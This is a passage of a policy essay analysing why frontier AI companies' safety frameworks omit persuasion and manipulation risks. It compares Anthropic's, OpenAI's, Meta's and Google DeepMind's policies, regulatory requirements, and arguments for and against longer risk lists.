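The filters also exclude harms other than persuasion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, names unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery as prominent risks that the frameworks emphasise less. Testers can easily check whether a model will produce such images, so measurability is no obstacle. The harm to a victim may be grave, but a threshold of thousands of deaths excludes it.

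Maynard calls the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and those a regulator selects for it the "safety differential". His main example is persuasion, a category that OpenAI removed from its own framework and then restored, under another name, in the document it wrote to comply with the law. In between, OpenAI handled persuasion at its own discretion, without published thresholds or promised responses. Maynard calls a risk an orphan if it matters to society but the companies' safety work is not organised to deal with it. He proposes defining risk as a threat to something people value, so that a company could list the loss of a fair election without first converting it into deaths or dollars. MIT's summary of the expert survey shows that this is feasible, since its examples of catastrophe include the collapse of democratic norms.

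Maynard sees little evidence that manipulation became more likely in the intervening year, and he credits regulators with the category's return. The trials of 2025 added some evidence that chatbots can sway voters, but OpenAI did not restore persuasion to its *Preparedness Framework*, so regulators remain the better explanation.

The paper is a preprint by one author. Maynard explains in *Just how good is Anthropic's Fable at researching and writing an academic paper?* that Anthropic's Fable 5 model drafted the first version under his direction on 2 and 3 July 2026, building on his earlier work on orphan risks. He then spent three days editing it line by line, but says in *Publish or Perish* that he left the model's ideas and analysis largely intact. He checked the claims and citations, and the company documents are public, so the paper's account of what those documents say is easier to trust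 than its interpretation of them. Because a product of one of the four companies did much of the comparing, Anthropic's documents are the obvious ones to check directly.

### Anthropic's two lists

From the start, Anthropic's definition of catastrophe excluded most cognitive attacks. A footnote to the *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0*, from September 2023, described a catastrophe as an event that causes thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, close to the figures OpenAI adopted in 2025. It also limited the term to "direct damage rather than broader societal processes where AI may play an indirect role". Anthropic called those processes important but outside the document's scope. This condition is separate from severity, because a slow societal process may do more damage than a sudden attack.

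The boundary between direct and indirect roles is also hard to draw. A model that advises a novice about a pathogen plays an indirect role too, since a person has to make and release the pathogen. With propaganda, the harm also depends on the choices of thousands of readers, which makes it harder to trace but not necessarily smaller.

By May 2025 Anthropic had a more specific reason for leaving out persuasion. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it recognised the potential risks of highly persuasive models but said the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood to include in our current commitments". It was consulting experts, and the footnote links to its own work on measuring how persuasive its models were.

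The same policy had a second, lesser list for capabilities that could pose serious risks but that Anthropic did not yet understand well enough to specify a threshold or the necessary safeguards. Cyber operations were the only entry, and Anthropic committed to consulting specialists, running tests and documenting any notable results. Anthropic did not explain why uncertainty put cyber operations on this list but kept persuasion off both. It may have doubted that persuasion could cause serious harm at all, which would be a stronger reason than the uncertainty it cited.

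In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate document, the *Frontier Compliance Framework*, to meet California's new law. According to Anthropic's summary, it covers harmful manipulation alongside cyber offence, CBRN threats, and AI sabotage and loss of control, and sets out tiers for evaluating models in these categories. If the tiers extend to manipulation, as the summary implies, Anthropic took seven months to grade a capability it had called too poorly understood, and did more than OpenAI did in 2026. California's law can't have required Anthropic to grade manipulation, because it doesn't include lying to the public among the means of catastrophe. The European code does require it, and Anthropic had announced that it intended to sign the code.

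In the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, Anthropic wrote that the voluntary policy is "not designed to be comprehensive" and that the company will meet wider legal duties through separate documents. The policy no longer defines catastrophe by a figure, but uses the term for harms such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". A campaign that discredited elections in a dozen countries might qualify, but the policy's thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research.

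Anthropic thus openly keeps two lists, and it describes the voluntary policy as its view of best practice. This fits Maynard's account closely. Google DeepMind fits it less well, because it faces the same pressures and still put manipulation in its framework in September 2025. The filters make it likely that a company will leave out a harm, but the company can still choose to include it.

### Harms that never reach a filter

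A company can filter out only what somebody has proposed. In two of the cases below, as far as the record shows, nobody had.

| Case | Harm left out | Most likely cause | Do the four filters explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US planners, 2003–06 | Influence operations | Blind spot: the officials who knew the threat dealt with it abroad | No |
| Facebook, 2016 | Political fake accounts | Blind spot: security staff were looking for hacking | No |
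| Britain, 2016–20 | Interference in democratic debate | No organisation took responsibility | No |
| Meta, 2025–26 | Political persuasion | Its criteria favour sudden or irreparable harm; it states no exclusion | Partly |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Persuasion | Stated: not well enough understood | Yes, measurability |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Persuasion | Stated: outside its definition of severe harm | Yes, severity |
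| California's law | Harm through persuasion | The law covers only certain means, for reasons it does not give | No |

Neither ignorance nor difficulty of measurement explains the gap in the British case. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of society-wide risks from AI, sorts them by accountability: whose actions lead to the harm, whether those people are unified, and whether they act deliberately. A company's framework suits a harm with one identifiable culprit who uses one model. When dozens of models and platforms contribute to a slow decline in public trust, there is no such culprit, so the decline is unlikely to appear in any one company's threat scenarios.

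*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (Mengesha, 2026) gives an economic reason for such gaps. Companies concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect the capacity to respond together when prevention fails, because whoever builds that capacity pays for it while everyone benefits. A company that paid to help cities rebut forged health notices would protect its rivals' users as well as its own. Even a company without rivals would have little reason to pay, since most of the benefit would go to the public.

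Sometimes the people who would naturally be responsible for managing a risk could also cause it, like a developer's own leaders in the coup scenario. Anthropic has partly addressed this in version 3.4, which recommends that developers whose models can automate research stop insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", from circumventing the rules on how they may use those models. But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following such recommendations on its own.

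A harm can make the list without a past attack to copy. Loss of control has no precedent, but many developers list it, probably because researchers had argued about it for years. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had chosen its priorities using commissioned research, specialists, forecasters, public research, internal discussion and conversations through the Frontier Model Forum. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) describes a similar process at OpenAI that also draws on the Forum. A harm that no profession studies is unlikely to come up in such a process. Influence operations do have specialists, but a team that copied past attacks would prepare for mass posting and might miss long private conversations.

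Slow harms can be large without forming a single incident. Suppose, with invented figures, that a campaign persuades 500,000 elderly people to give up flu vaccination, which would have cut each person's risk of dying each winter from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The campaign then causes about 250 deaths a winter, scattered among hundreds of hospitals, and 2,500 over ten winters. That is enough deaths to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but a lawyer would not call any one day's events an incident. Meta and OpenAI could still exclude the campaign because they require a harm to be instantaneous or irremediable.

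### The cost of a longer list

In *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, the Frontier Model Forum ties the frameworks to large-scale risks to public safety and national security, and discusses why they include only selected domains. Limited testing capacity is a good reason to be selective. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model needed a new comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements. A company that tested all 24 subdomains of the MIT catalogue on that schedule would run 24 sets of tests each time. Google DeepMind recruited more than 10,000 people to study manipulation by one model. If specialists are busy with such work when a model that can help make a pathogen is due for release, the company could release it without adequate testing and cause harm that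 could be impossible to undo.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, notes that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks in particular domains instead of focusing solely on catastrophe. Cohere's framework received the lowest score in SaferAI's comparison, which hints that covering more kinds of harm may weaken a framework, though one company is weak evidence.

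This argument justifies setting priorities, but a harm can be listed without a full programme of tests. Anthropic does this with its lesser list, OpenAI with its research categories and Google DeepMind with its exploratory level. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford, held a workshop on risk tiers and recommended systematic qualitative modelling where quantitative estimates fail. For manipulation, that could mean a written scenario, a rough range for the damage and a date for review, which a small team could produce in weeks.

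A short list is also safer in an industry that can withstand unexpected failures. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), from a research institute that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, points out that nuclear plants have such robust and redundant safety practices that operators can often recover from several unprecedented failures. AI developers have no comparable practices, so omitting a harm from their lists is more dangerous. Limited resources are a sound reason not to test fully for every harm, but they don't explain why persuasion is missing from the lesser lists too.

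### Thresholds that have to bind

A threshold is useful only if the company will act on it. Engineers, managers and outsiders have to agree on when a model has crossed it, or executives who want to release the model will argue that it hasn't. Once they have done that for a vague threshold, they may find it easier to do the same for the biological one. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares the frameworks with international standards for managing risk, and counts predefined risks and capability thresholds among the concrete mechanisms the frameworks introduced. Such thresholds are much easier to set for a few well-defined dangers than for persuasion, where OpenAI never defined its term "country-wide change agent".

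But the thresholds for the accepted categories are not very clear either. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that many of them do not explicitly link capabilities to real-world impact, the same complaint usually made about tests of persuasion. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that some companies may weaken their safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones.

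Anthropic has moved even further from fixed thresholds. In version 3.4, it says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed one, and it instead asks developers to make a strong argument for safety. Developers could make the same kind of argument about manipulation, that their model would not significantly raise the chance of a successful campaign against an election.

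The case for a short list holds when the consequences of listing a harm are drastic. A company should not promise to stop training a model based on a persuasion score that nobody knows how to interpret, but it could still promise to run the test and publish the score.

### Who decides what counts as manipulation

Safeguards against biological weapons block requests that few people have a legitimate reason to make, but safeguards against persuasion would affect speechwriters, preachers, charities and anyone preparing for an argument with a relative. To enforce them, a company would have to read political conversations and decide which were manipulative, and in Google DeepMind's study experts and laypeople agreed on this no better than chance. Staff would probably rely on their own politics, or on those of whichever government regulates the company. An authoritarian government could insist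 that arguments for the opposition were manipulation. If a handful of companies decided which arguments hundreds of millions of people could get help with, they might damage public debate more than any influence operation investigators have caught so far.

This is the strongest argument for a short list, but it concerns what a company does after a test. The British institute's work shows that the test itself doesn't require judging anyone's opinions. A developer whose model scored high could also respond without judging content, by limiting the number of automated accounts, checking the identity of customers who send messages in bulk, or warning election authorities. Facebook tried to take this approach with fake accounts in 2017.

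Companies also police opinion already, through usage rules such as Anthropic's ban on spreading misinformation. If a framework leaves out persuasion, this policing continues, but outsiders lose the published tests and thresholds they could use to judge it. The argument therefore holds against safeguards that depend on content. It is also a reason for European officials to be careful, since a company that fears a fine may find it easiest to refuse all political requests.

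### Remedies outside the companies

OpenAI's argument that persuasion needs society-wide remedies applies to other developers too, and an operator shut out by one company can use another company's model. Better-funded election authorities and stricter rules for platforms would probably help more than another test. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, an AI as Normal Technology essay that rejects forecasts of human extinction from AI, partly supports this view. It describes AI as amplifying existing systemic risks and argues that society invests too little in resilience against them.

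The essay's own example shows the weakness of relying on others. A 2019 report convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that adequate pandemic preparation would cost most countries $1–2 per person a year. Since 2009, at least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations on pandemic preparation, most of which governments never carried out. Defences against influence operations have also weakened in the United States, where several federal offices set up to counter them have closed.

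The argument also applies to biology, where vaccines and disease surveillance are likewise outside the companies' control. The essay accepts this and objects to treating AI's contribution to biological risk as an AI safety problem. Companies that keep biology on the list need another reason to treat persuasion differently. One is the difference in marginal risk, since expert advice may be the one thing a novice with a pathogen lacks, while a propagandist has many substitutes for any particular model. That reason is strong for mass posting but weaker for long private conversations, in which chatbots have outperformed professional persuaders.

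Most of the repair has to happen outside AI developers, but the people responsible for it need information that only developers can provide early. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises in version 3.4 to identify the most worrying routes to an attack, write recommendations for early detection and response, and share them with policymakers. A developer could do the same for influence campaigns without restricting anyone's speech, though it would first have to measure how persuasive its models are.
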